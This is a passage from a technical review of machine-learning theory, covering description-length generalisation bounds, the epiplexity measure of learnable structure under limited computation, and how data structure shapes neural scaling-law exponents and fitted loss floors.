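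They then trained models of different sizes until each reached the same loss. The larger models had shorter descriptions, even though the parameter counts varied by about a factor of 100. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens, and therefore fewer transmitted selections, to reach a given loss. The largest model's description took well under 1 bit per parameter, which is impossible for any method that stores at least one bit for every parameter. Ensembles that averaged the predictions of up to eight networks also took fewer bits in total than a single network with the same loss.

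A larger network can be simpler in the sense of having a shorter description, but that description takes more computation to decode because the receiver has to run the student's entire training process. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reduction in length comes from this extra computation. They suggest that smaller models might also have shorter descriptions if the code could use a larger model to encode their training data.

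Larger models trained on proportionally more data reach a lower loss and contain more information in total, but this information grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Compute-optimal models needed about 1 bit per parameter, and this figure fell as a power of model size once the researchers excluded the smallest models. For comparison, Morris and colleagues' models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter when trained on random strings. With 20 training tokens per parameter, 1 bit per parameter is only 0.05 bits per token.

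Shortening the code tightens the bound considerably. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and 20 tokens per parameter, the terms $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ add up to 2.03 nats at 4 bits per parameter, 0.64 at 1 bit and 0.37 at half a bit. The requential bounds for compute-optimal models are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even though Qiu and colleagues favored rounding by assuming it would not increase the loss. The earlier bounds of Finzi and colleagues used real 4-bit rounding, which does increase the loss.

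The new bounds also improved with size. For a model with 247 million parameters that predicts web text one character at a time, the guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats per character. If the number of bits per parameter keeps falling, the guaranteed gap will approach zero. But the largest model in these experiments had a billion parameters, so applying this trend to the largest current models is a big extrapolation.

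The code's length also reflects overfitting, unlike the size of a 4-bit parameter file, which stays fixed during training. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew with every pass, and the bound was best after about one pass.

### What a description length can't show

A short code guarantees a small generalisation gap. Failing to find one doesn't prove that a network is incompressible, because there is no general way to find the shortest description, and a better method may compress it. For instance, the parameters of an untrained network look like random noise, but the architecture and a random seed reproduce them exactly.

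Even a network with no short description can have a tiny gap between its average loss on a sample and its true loss. Suppose someone sets a billion bits of parameters by tossing coins and only then collects 10 million test examples. The choice of network didn't depend on these examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with at least 95% probability the network's average loss on the examples is at most about 0.0004 below its true loss. The gap depends on how training used the data, and the total description length can greatly overestimate that use. Lotfi and colleagues accordingly do not claim that networks must be compressible to generalise.

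A network can have a small gap between training and test error and still predict badly. The random network in this example has a tiny gap but is useless. A bound on the error is only good if the training error is also low, which is why extreme compression often doesn't help.

Another limitation of the requential code is that its guarantee applies only to the student, which is the model it describes. If a company trained a model in the ordinary way, the code would describe a second model trained to imitate it. The two may behave similarly on typical text but differ in rare cases. For example, the original might have memorised a private phone number that it produces only after a particular sentence. If that sentence never appears in the synthetic batches, the student may never learn the number. We could not then tell from the student's short description whether the original had memorised it.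 The same problem affects rounded networks, though usually less severely because they keep most of the original's parameters.

The requential code can also be longer than necessary, because it never gets shorter when the student forgets something. Neither the code nor the bounds explain why training finds compressible networks. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own argument, which derives the low information content from the shape of the loss curve but doesn't explain why the curve has that shape.

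### Prequential regret

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (October 2026) tried to justify the prequential estimate more rigorously. They consider a classifier whose training images the sender and receiver already share. The prequential regret is the length of the prequential code for the labels minus their code length under the final network. This difference was 13 million bits in the example above. They prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least as large as the information that the final parameters contain about the training labels, given the images.

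The condition requires the trained network to give all the training labels together at least as high a probability as an observer would after seeing the images and the final parameters. The observer also knows how training worked and how likely each set of labels was beforehand. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits the labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same parameters. It fails if the network fits the labels poorly or if its parameters almost uniquely identify the labels.

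This is a demanding assumption. A network that gives each of 15,000 labels a probability of 0.999 gives all of them together a probability of only about 3 in 10 million. The parameters would therefore have to leave considerable doubt about the labels. But changing a single label usually changes the trained parameters at least slightly, so parameters stored at full precision may identify the labels almost exactly. Yang and colleagues say they can't check the condition directly for realistic networks.

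They also derive bounds on the error on a fixed test set, but these guarantee nothing. The code in their proof must describe both the trained parameters and which examples were used for training. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, there are about $2^{39{,}000}$ ways to split the images. If a network is right on every training image and wrong on every test image, the chance that a random split would separate the images in exactly this way is about one in $2^{39{,}000}$. The bound rules out only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, and including the split in the code already lowers that threshold below this chance. The bound therefore never rules out complete failure on the test set, however small the regret is. The version for randomised training has the same problem.

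The experimental results look better. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different depths and training settings. Among those with training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92. An estimate of the information in the parameters, taken from earlier research, had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error. The regret also correlated strongly with the gap for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Three of these failed to fit even their training data and had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length.

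But a strong correlation is hardly surprising, because the prequential code tests the network on new data at every step. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network predicted the labels of the last block, about 12% of the training images, after training only on the other 88%. Its loss on that block is therefore close to an ordinary test loss. Subtracting the final training loss gives roughly the generalisation gap, whether or not the regret measures how much information the parameters contain.

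## When limited computation makes the predictor larger than the generator

With unlimited time, a predictor never has to be much longer than the program that generates its data, because it can run that program itself. A predictor with limited time may not be able to run it, and may then need to be longer than the generator. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as a measure of how much structure such a predictor needs.

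### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

The definition adds a time limit to the two-part code. It considers every program $P$ that can, within $T$ steps, give the probability of any possible dataset and also draw samples from those probabilities. For a random dataset $X$, the best program $P^*$ is the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

which is the program's own length plus the expected code length of the data. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity $S_T(X)$. The expected code length under $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$, the part of the data that looks random to a predictor with that much time.

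A million tosses of a fair coin have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best program only has to assign every string the same probability. A sequence that alternates 0 and 1 has very little of either.

The definition doesn't remove every ambiguity of two-part codes. For the repeating block of a million random bits, a model that stores the block and one that copies it give almost equal total code lengths, so a change of programming language that shifts these totals by a few bits could move the epiplexity from a few dozen bits to a million.

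A longer time limit never makes the smallest total larger, since every program that meets a short limit also meets a longer one. But the program's share of that total can grow or shrink. The formal definition limits only the time to run the program, not the time to find it, so a program with a secret key written into it qualifies even if no fast method could work out the key from the data. For trained networks, Finzi and colleagues count the computation for both training the network and evaluating it on the data.

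### Data that look random to every fast predictor

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator is practically indistinguishable from coin tosses to any polynomial-time test. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because only the seed is random. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is nevertheless close to a million bits, and that the epiplexity is at most a small constant plus a negligible term.

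Their proof uses a good predictor as a test for randomness. A predictor can save $t$ or more bits on at most a fraction $2^{-t}$ of all strings, so it rarely saves many bits on coin tosses. If a fast predictor saved many bits on the generator's output, counting the bits saved would distinguish that output from coin tosses. No fast test can do this for a secure generator, so the average saving is at most about one bit.

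The limit on epiplexity follows by subtraction. The program that treats all strings as equally likely has a total description length of a million bits plus a constant, and the best program's total can't be larger. The time-bounded entropy accounts for nearly all of those bits, which leaves almost none for the program.

A fast predictor therefore learns essentially nothing from these data, although a short program produced them. The result also conflicts with the usual rule that deterministic processing can't add information. That rule assumes unlimited computation. For a predictor with limited time, the generator turns 256 random bits into nearly a million. (The theorem assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.)

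### Three rules of eight bits each

Simple programs can also produce data that contains a lot to learn. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. These three bits have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

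Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row after 48 steps. They compared three rules on datasets of 100 million predicted cells.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | close to the maximum | almost none |
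| 54 | Its old value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | medium | high |

Rule 15 only shifts the pattern one place and flips every cell at each step. On a row whose ends are joined, 48 steps move the pattern 48 places, and the flips cancel out. The networks learned this quickly. With rule 30, the loss didn't improve during training, as if the final rows were random. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the networks used more computation.

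These results depend heavily on using transformers. An ordinary program can compute all 48 steps with 3,072 table lookups, far less work than a typical transformer does on the same row. Given that much time, the best program under the formal definition is a short simulator, and the time-bounded entropy is close to zero for all three rules. The networks had to produce the final row directly, which probably kept them from learning to simulate the steps. In another experiment, a transformer did reach the lowest possible loss on eight steps of rule 30.

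### Inferring what the generator chose

The writer of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues take this example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and test the idea with two artificial sources.

The first source starts with 32 random cells and applies rule 30 for four steps. It then deletes the first $h$ cells of the starting row, with $h$ between 0 and 5. The network is given the remaining cells and has to predict the final row. If two cells are missing, there are four possible starting rows. A predictor could run the rule on all four and, after each new cell of the final row, discard any that conflict with it.

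The networks' loss fell to $h$ bits per row, the lowest possible value. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with $h$, which is consistent with trying all $2^h$ possibilities. The networks' epiplexity also grew as more cells were hidden, even though the generator only runs the rule once and deletes a few bits.

A hand-written program for this search would need little more than a loop around the generator. The search would mostly add running time, and the program's length would hardly depend on $h$. A predictor has to be much longer than its generator only if the search takes too much computation and the alternative takes many bits to describe.

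The second source has such an alternative. It uses eight symbols and a random table that gives, for each symbol, the probabilities of the next symbol. The source prints the table without the entries for $h$ of the symbols, then prints a sequence of 512 symbols drawn from the full table. If nothing is missing, the network only has to look up probabilities. If the whole table is missing, it has to estimate them by counting which symbols followed which earlier in the sequence. If part of the table is missing, it needs both methods.

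The networks first learned to look up the visible probabilities and later learned to estimate the hidden ones. Their final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that uses both methods. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was. The generator never has to estimate a probability, so the networks learned a method that the generator doesn't contain.

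Predicting the source with hidden states A and B similarly takes more running memory than generating it, but a large gap in memory needn't come with a large gap in program length.

Finzi and colleagues argue that models can need to infer hidden causes even when they don't predict one symbol at a time. To give the probability of a complete example, a model has to account for every hidden cause that could have produced it. A variational autoencoder, for instance, is a generative model trained with a second network, the encoder, which infers hidden causes from examples. The model can draw new samples without the encoder.

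### Learning patterns instead of simulating

A predictor can also need a longer program because it lacks the computation to simulate a rule, even if the rule is simple and nothing is hidden. Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Some of its patterns stay still, some oscillate, and others, such as gliders, travel across the grid. A predictor without enough time to simulate every step could recognise these patterns and learn how they move and collide. Its program would then have to describe many kinds of pattern instead of one short rule.

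Finzi and colleagues tested this idea with 64 steps of rule 54. Some transformers predicted the final row directly. Others, called looped transformers, predicted every fourth row in turn, reaching the final row in 16 stages. The intermediate rows counted towards both the computing time and the description length.

Shorter stages make each prediction simpler. After four steps, a cell depends on at most nine cells of the earlier row, while after 64 steps it can depend on the entire row. Dividing the work into two, four or eight stages gave no advantage over direct prediction. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these stages were still too hard to predict to make the extra work of the intermediate rows worthwhile.

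With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with computation. Past a certain point, the looped networks did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the looped networks had learned to simulate the rule. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks had been learning about gliders and their collisions. Description lengths alone can't confirm this, because they don't show which patterns a network uses.

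This drop is an exception to the usual trend. For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise with computation, since simulating the data from the laws of physics would take far too much computation. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner is given the simulator's code. The code would help only a learner with enough computation to run it.

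Chess has a similar trade-off. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but it would take impossibly long. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, uses networks with tens of millions of parameters, although the rules fit in a few hundred bytes. The networks also have a short description, since the training program and its random seed could reproduce them, but this would require repeating thousands of hours of training on specialised chips. The networks' information content is therefore large only under a time limit too short to repeat the training.

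Even when simulation can't give a useful forecast, there may be structure to learn. The Lorenz system is a set of three simple equations in which small differences grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict its state after enough time for an error to grow by a factor of about $e^{30}$, or ten trillion. They gave the model the starting state with only ten bits per coordinate, which was too imprecise to help, and the loss was nearly the same without it. The model still learned the butterfly-shaped distribution of states that the system reaches in the long run, which isn't obvious from the equations.

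### What the theorems leave open

Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. However, their proof guarantees only logarithmic growth in the length of the data.

Their proof uses a source with a fixed secret key. The source prints a random string $x$, followed by a scrambled output that depends on $x$ and the key. A program that contains the key can predict the second part perfectly from the first. A fast program without the key can predict it well for only a negligible share of keys, since otherwise it would break the scrambling. There are few short programs, so for at least one key no short, fast program predicts well, and the best fast program for that key must be longer.

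For data of a million bits, the key in this construction has about 200,000 bits. If we ignore the requirement that the key be long enough for the proof to apply, the proof guarantees only about 18 bits of epiplexity. A program that contains the key is about 200,000 bits long, and the best program can't be much longer. The true epiplexity could therefore lie almost anywhere between 18 and 200,000 bits. The proof shows that a suitable key exists but doesn't identify one.

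The theorem also doesn't show that a predictor has to be longer than its generator, because the generator contains the key as well. Finzi and colleagues only call it likely that the gap can grow without limit, even if the predictor has somewhat more time than the generator. They argue that no single fast method can work backwards from the output of every generator, so predictors for different generators would need different shortcuts, some of which could take many bits to describe. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof. The experiment with the partly hidden table is a small example of it.

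The argument about learned patterns has the same status. Finzi and colleagues call a system emergent if slow and fast predictors need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the slow predictor needs a longer program to predict many steps, and this difference keeps growing as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition. The rule 54 experiment used a row of fixed size, so it couldn't test whether the difference keeps growing.

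### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared natural datasets, using networks with up to 160 million parameters and a limit of $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Each dataset had 5 billion tokens, where a token was one character of web text, one character of chess notation, or one pixel of a small greyscale image.

Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels, was random to the networks. Epiplexity was also a tiny fraction of the total for text and chess.

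The researchers then used published formulas for how loss falls with more parameters and data to estimate the epiplexity of a trillion tokens. With unlimited computation, the fitted values imply about 90 billion bits for language, 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and 14 billion for images encoded as 32 by 32 symbols from a learned visual vocabulary. The comparison between language and images therefore depends on what counts as a token. It also depends on the amount of data, since the formula for language gives about five times as much epiplexity for ten times as many tokens.

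The figures for a trillion tokens use the prequential estimate, while those for 5 billion use the requential code. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger, but the two usually rank similar datasets in much the same order. Both depend on the chosen architecture and training method. Finzi and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be too small to change the order of clearly different datasets. This isn't guaranteed, since a simple simulator would have beaten every network on the cellular automaton rule 30.

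Even the order in which a network sees the data can change the result. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with either the moves or the final board position first. The position is easy to work out from the moves, but a network that sees the position first has to infer which moves could have led to it. With enough computation, the board-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With small compute budgets the difference disappeared, perhaps because the networks learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

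Shannon entropy doesn't depend on the order in which the data is predicted. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order can matter for time-bounded entropy, assuming there are one-way functions that map strings of a given length one-to-one onto strings of the same length.

### Does more structure help on other tasks?

A network that has learned more structure may be able to reuse it elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues fine-tuned the chess networks on two new tasks. The board-first networks solved chess puzzles about as well as the moves-first ones and were better at judging which side had the advantage. But the researchers stress that epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure, not its relevance.

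In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Hongmin Li (2026) built a case where the two diverge. Sequences in both artificial datasets had a long background followed by a short signal. In dataset A, the background was elaborate and repetitive, but only 10% of the sequences had a useful signal. In dataset B, the background was simpler and 95% had one. Li trained a small transformer on each dataset, froze it, and tested how well a classifier could identify the signal from the transformer's internal activity when the background changed.

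Dataset A scored higher on Li's measure of learned structure in all three runs, but the network trained on dataset B was more accurate in two of them. The measure was essentially the lowest loss on held-out data, which is a poor substitute for epiplexity because very simple data can have a low loss and almost no epiplexity. The experiment therefore illustrates the difference between total and relevant structure, but it does not test how well epiplexity itself predicts performance.

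Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the original paper's claim about transfer more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Some of them had worked on the original paper, and they described the claim as "largely untested". They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code, and measured each model's accuracy on seven other tasks. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy was 0.88, but this is weak evidence because there were only five data points (p = 0.05).

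They also used epiplexity to choose training data. Their method fits a curve to the loss on each kind of text, predicts which kinds would add the most epiplexity, and samples those more often. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3% with this method, 42.2% with the original mixture and 42.8% with the best earlier method they tested. For the smaller models, it was 39.5% with this method, 38.7% with the original mixture and 39.4% with the earlier method, so the advantage over the earlier method was well within the variation between runs.

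*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither the prequential nor the requential code naturally gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and could guide training directly, which is an obstacle to wider use. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating only how much epiplexity the next step would add.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) applied the prequential estimate to programs that generate artificial training data. Networks pretrained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The loss that remained on the artificial data was almost uncorrelated with this perplexity. But epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches, a program from an intermediate round had higher epiplexity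 than the final one, even though the final program led to better predictions.

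## How the structure of the data sets the gain from a larger model

The epiplexity estimates for a trillion tokens relied on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as its size and training data grow. The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

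$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss of a network that is too small, which would remain even with unlimited training data. The third is the extra loss from limited training. $E$, the irreducible loss, is what remains when size and data are both unlimited. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the loss falls as the model grows.

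### Ten times as many parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues obtained $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, with the loss in nats per token. A later refit corrected some of these constants, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they still give a good idea of the parameter term.

For 1 billion parameters, $N^{0.34}$ is about 1,148, so the term is 406.4/1,148, or 0.354 nats. For 10 billion parameters, it is 406.4/2,512, or 0.162 nats. The increase in size lowers the loss by about 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per token. Going from 10 to 100 billion parameters lowers it by only another 0.09 nats. Halving the term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, whatever the starting size.

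For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 nats. The model's limited size contributes 0.08 nats and its limited data 0.16. Most of the loss, 1.69 nats, is the constant $E$, which nobody has observed directly.

### Whether $E$ is the entropy rate

Hoffmann and colleagues call $E$ the entropy of natural text because, if unlimited model size and data removed all of a network's error, only the source's entropy would remain in the loss. There are several reasons to doubt that $E$ equals this entropy.

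Their derivation compares each network with an ideal predictor limited to the network's maximum context. So even in theory, $E$ is the uncertainty that remains after a limited amount of text, and it exceeds the entropy rate if older text would improve the prediction. $E$ may also depend on the type of network. A fit to the losses of the transformers that failed to learn cellular automaton rule 30 would put $E$ at nearly one bit per cell, although the starting row determines every cell.

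The value of $E$ also depends on how researchers fit the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. Their refit raised $E$ to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and $\beta$ to 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. The refit hardly changed the parameter term, which is 0.36 nats at 1 billion parameters and 0.16 at 10 billion. The gain from a larger model thus seems fairly well determined, but the refit changed $E$ by more than Chinchilla's entire parameter term.

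A different formula can move $E$ much further. The standard one implies that extra parameters reduce the loss by the same amount however much data the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that parameters and data help more when they increase together, and proposed

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)^k.$$

This reduced the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on Farseer, an earlier collection of 404 runs. The floor fell sharply in both cases.

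| Training runs | $E$ in one fit | $E$ in another fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 (original) | 1.82 (refit) |
| Videau and colleagues | 1.75 (standard formula) | 1.14 (with exponent $k$) |
| Farseer | 0.45 (standard formula) | 0.03 (with exponent $k$) |

Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the floor for Farseer is close to zero, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off. Before that point, a slowly falling term is hard to tell from a constant.

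Even with a single formula, many sets of constants fit the data about equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched for alternative fits to four published collections of runs and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest training compute. Among fits at least as good as the standard one, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation in the standard method explains some of this difference, but on artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the standard formula described Hoffmann and colleagues' data well but predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

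Estimates for text have these problems. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte with contexts of 512 bytes, compared with 0.638 for the best model it used. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates over context length instead, and finds four floors for one collection of web text, from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character, depending on which language model supplied the losses. A source has only one entropy rate, so at least some of these values reflect the models or the fit.

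The same work gives a floor of 0.69 bits per character for Wikipedia, but Gemma-4-31B compressed newer encyclopedia articles to 0.56 bits per byte. The texts differ, but this result is still a reason not to treat the fitted floor as a limit. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for language converge extremely slowly, so the limiting value is still unknown.

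### Surfaces and skills

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, explain $\alpha$ through the geometry of the data. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions, inside a much larger space of possible inputs. A network with $N$ parameters can approximate a smooth function on this surface with about $N$ flat pieces, each about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. The error from fitting a flat piece to a curved function is proportional to the square of the piece's width, and the extra loss is proportional to the square of that error. The extra loss therefore falls as $N^{-4/d}$, so $\alpha \approx 4/d$.

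An exponent of 0.34 corresponds to about 12 dimensions. In 12 dimensions, halving the width of the pieces takes $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times as many pieces and reduces the extra loss by a factor of 16.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the prediction by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, which let them vary the dimension and measure it separately from the exponent. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. The prediction is harder to interpret for text, because text consists of discrete symbols and has a dimension only once it is represented numerically. That dimension depends on the representation as well as the text.

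*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead divides what a network learns into separate skills, which the network learns in order of how often it needs them. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1+a}$, and every skill takes the same number of parameters. A network with room for $n$ skills lacks all the rarer ones, whose frequencies sum to an amount proportional to $n^{-a}$. Since $n$ is proportional to $N$, the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-a}$, so $\alpha = a$.

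The same model predicts the data exponent. If a network must encounter a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, $D$ tokens are enough for roughly $D^{1/(1+a)}$ skills, so $\beta = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.34$, this gives 0.25. The 2022 estimate of 0.28 is fairly close to this prediction, but the refitted value of 0.37 (standard error 0.02) is much higher. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which the predictions are good for parameters but too low for the training-step exponent. It proposes a variant that accounts for faster learning with modern optimisers and makes the two exponents equal.

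Michaud and colleagues used toy datasets to confirm the link between skill frequencies and loss. They then sorted a language model's predictions into skills using its gradients, the directions in which training would change its parameters. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law that matched the model's scaling exponent, though they call this result tentative.

The two explanations may apply to different kinds of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the data as points that link at random into clusters. In one regime, the clusters act as skills with power-law frequencies. In the other, the loss depends on how finely a network can approximate the data distribution, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

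### Grammar and the statistics of text

Words in a sentence group into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues studied artificial languages in which hidden rules generate text through several levels of this kind. A network receives only the final symbols, but it can recover the hidden levels from correlations between short strings and later symbols. With more data, it can use longer contexts. These early experiments were small, and the theory made no direct prediction for natural language.

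A later derivation by the same group, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicts the data exponent from two measurements on text. The correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-c}$, and the loss that an ideal predictor could still remove with context beyond $n$ tokens falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. The argument then has three steps:

1. Correlations estimated from $D$ tokens have a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt D$.
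2. A network can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about $D^{1/(2c)}$, where they become as weak as this error.
3. If the network makes good use of the context within this distance, its loss above the floor falls as $D^{-\gamma/(2c)}$.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, $\gamma$ is 0.325 and $c$ is 0.88, so the predicted data exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and removes about 35% of the loss above the floor. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so ten times as much text removes about 28%. Both predictions matched the measured learning curves, within error, over most of the range where the researchers expected the theory to hold.

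This result is impressive because the researchers didn't adjust the predicted exponent to fit the learning curves. They had to estimate $\gamma$ from the losses of trained networks, but several architectures gave consistent values. The tests covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context. The theory also assumes that networks learn to use nearby tokens faster than their usable context grows, an assumption the researchers expect to fail for shallow networks. The theory explains the gain from more data, but not $\alpha$, the gain from more parameters.

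This test doesn't determine the value of $E$ either. The curves for different context lengths coincide when the whole loss is rescaled, without subtracting a floor, so the test is consistent with a floor of zero over these short contexts.

### Features that share dimensions

In the explanations so far, the exponents depend on the data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that $\alpha$ can be largely independent of the data. A network represents features of its input as directions in its internal activity, and it may represent far more features than it has dimensions. The directions then overlap, which is called superposition, and the features interfere with one another.

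If a network represents only the most common features and keeps them separate, the loss depends on how often the missing features occur, much as in Michaud and colleagues' model. If the network represents all the features in overlapping directions, the loss comes from interference between them. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so doubling the width $m$ halves the interference. Liu and colleagues found in a toy model that the loss was inversely proportional to width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

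They report that four families of open language models have strong superposition and match the toy model quantitatively, and that Chinchilla's scaling law also agrees with it. A rough check supports the last claim. From the smallest to the largest model whose dimensions Hoffmann and colleagues list in their compute comparison, the width grows from 640 to 3,584 and the parameter count from 73 million to 6.8 billion, so the parameter count grows roughly as the width to the power 2.6. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for parameters then corresponds to about 0.9 for width, close to the predicted 1.

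That agreement doesn't rule out the other explanations, since a 12-dimensional surface also gives an exponent of about 0.34. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that networks can follow power laws even on artificial data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs. A better way to tell the explanations apart is to change the data and keep the networks the same. Under Liu and colleagues' theory, $\alpha$ should stay about the same as long as features overlap strongly.

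### Grammars that are harder to compress

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, experimented with six artificial grammars, varying the number of symbols, the number of grammatical categories, the number of rules for each category and the length of the rules. The simplest grammar had 20 symbols and 3 categories, and gzip compressed its output to 11% of its original size. The most complex had 2,000 symbols and 100 categories, and gzip compressed its output to 61%.

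For each grammar, Pandey trained models of six sizes, from about 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. He fitted the standard formula to each grammar's results and published the constants for five grammars. From the most to the least compressible of those five grammars, $\alpha$ fell from 1.05 to 0.56 and $\beta$ from 1.31 to 0.14.

These exponents determine how best to use extra computation. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, and the formula's minimum for a compute budget $C$ has

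$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

According to the fits, the best way to use ten times the compute on the most compressible grammar is to have 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as much data. For the least compressible grammar, it is to have 1.6 times as many parameters and 6.3 times as much data. The best split thus shifted towards more data when the grammar was less compressible.

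Two further tests suggest that vocabulary size alone doesn't explain this. The exponents still shifted when Pandey fixed the number of symbols at 300 and varied the other properties, but they didn't shift noticeably when he varied the grammars and kept compressibility between 0.32 and 0.40.

The change in $\alpha$ suggests the data matter, but it doesn't refute Liu and colleagues. The simplest grammar has so few symbols that even the narrowest network, with 64 dimensions, may not need overlapping features.

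The fits also look fragile. The largest model had at most 0.07 training tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. One of the published values of $E$ is −1,693, which is probably a logarithm, since a loss can't be negative. If so, the fitted minimum loss is zero for the second-hardest of the five grammars and about 3.2 nats for the hardest. gzip also can't distinguish randomness from learnable structure.

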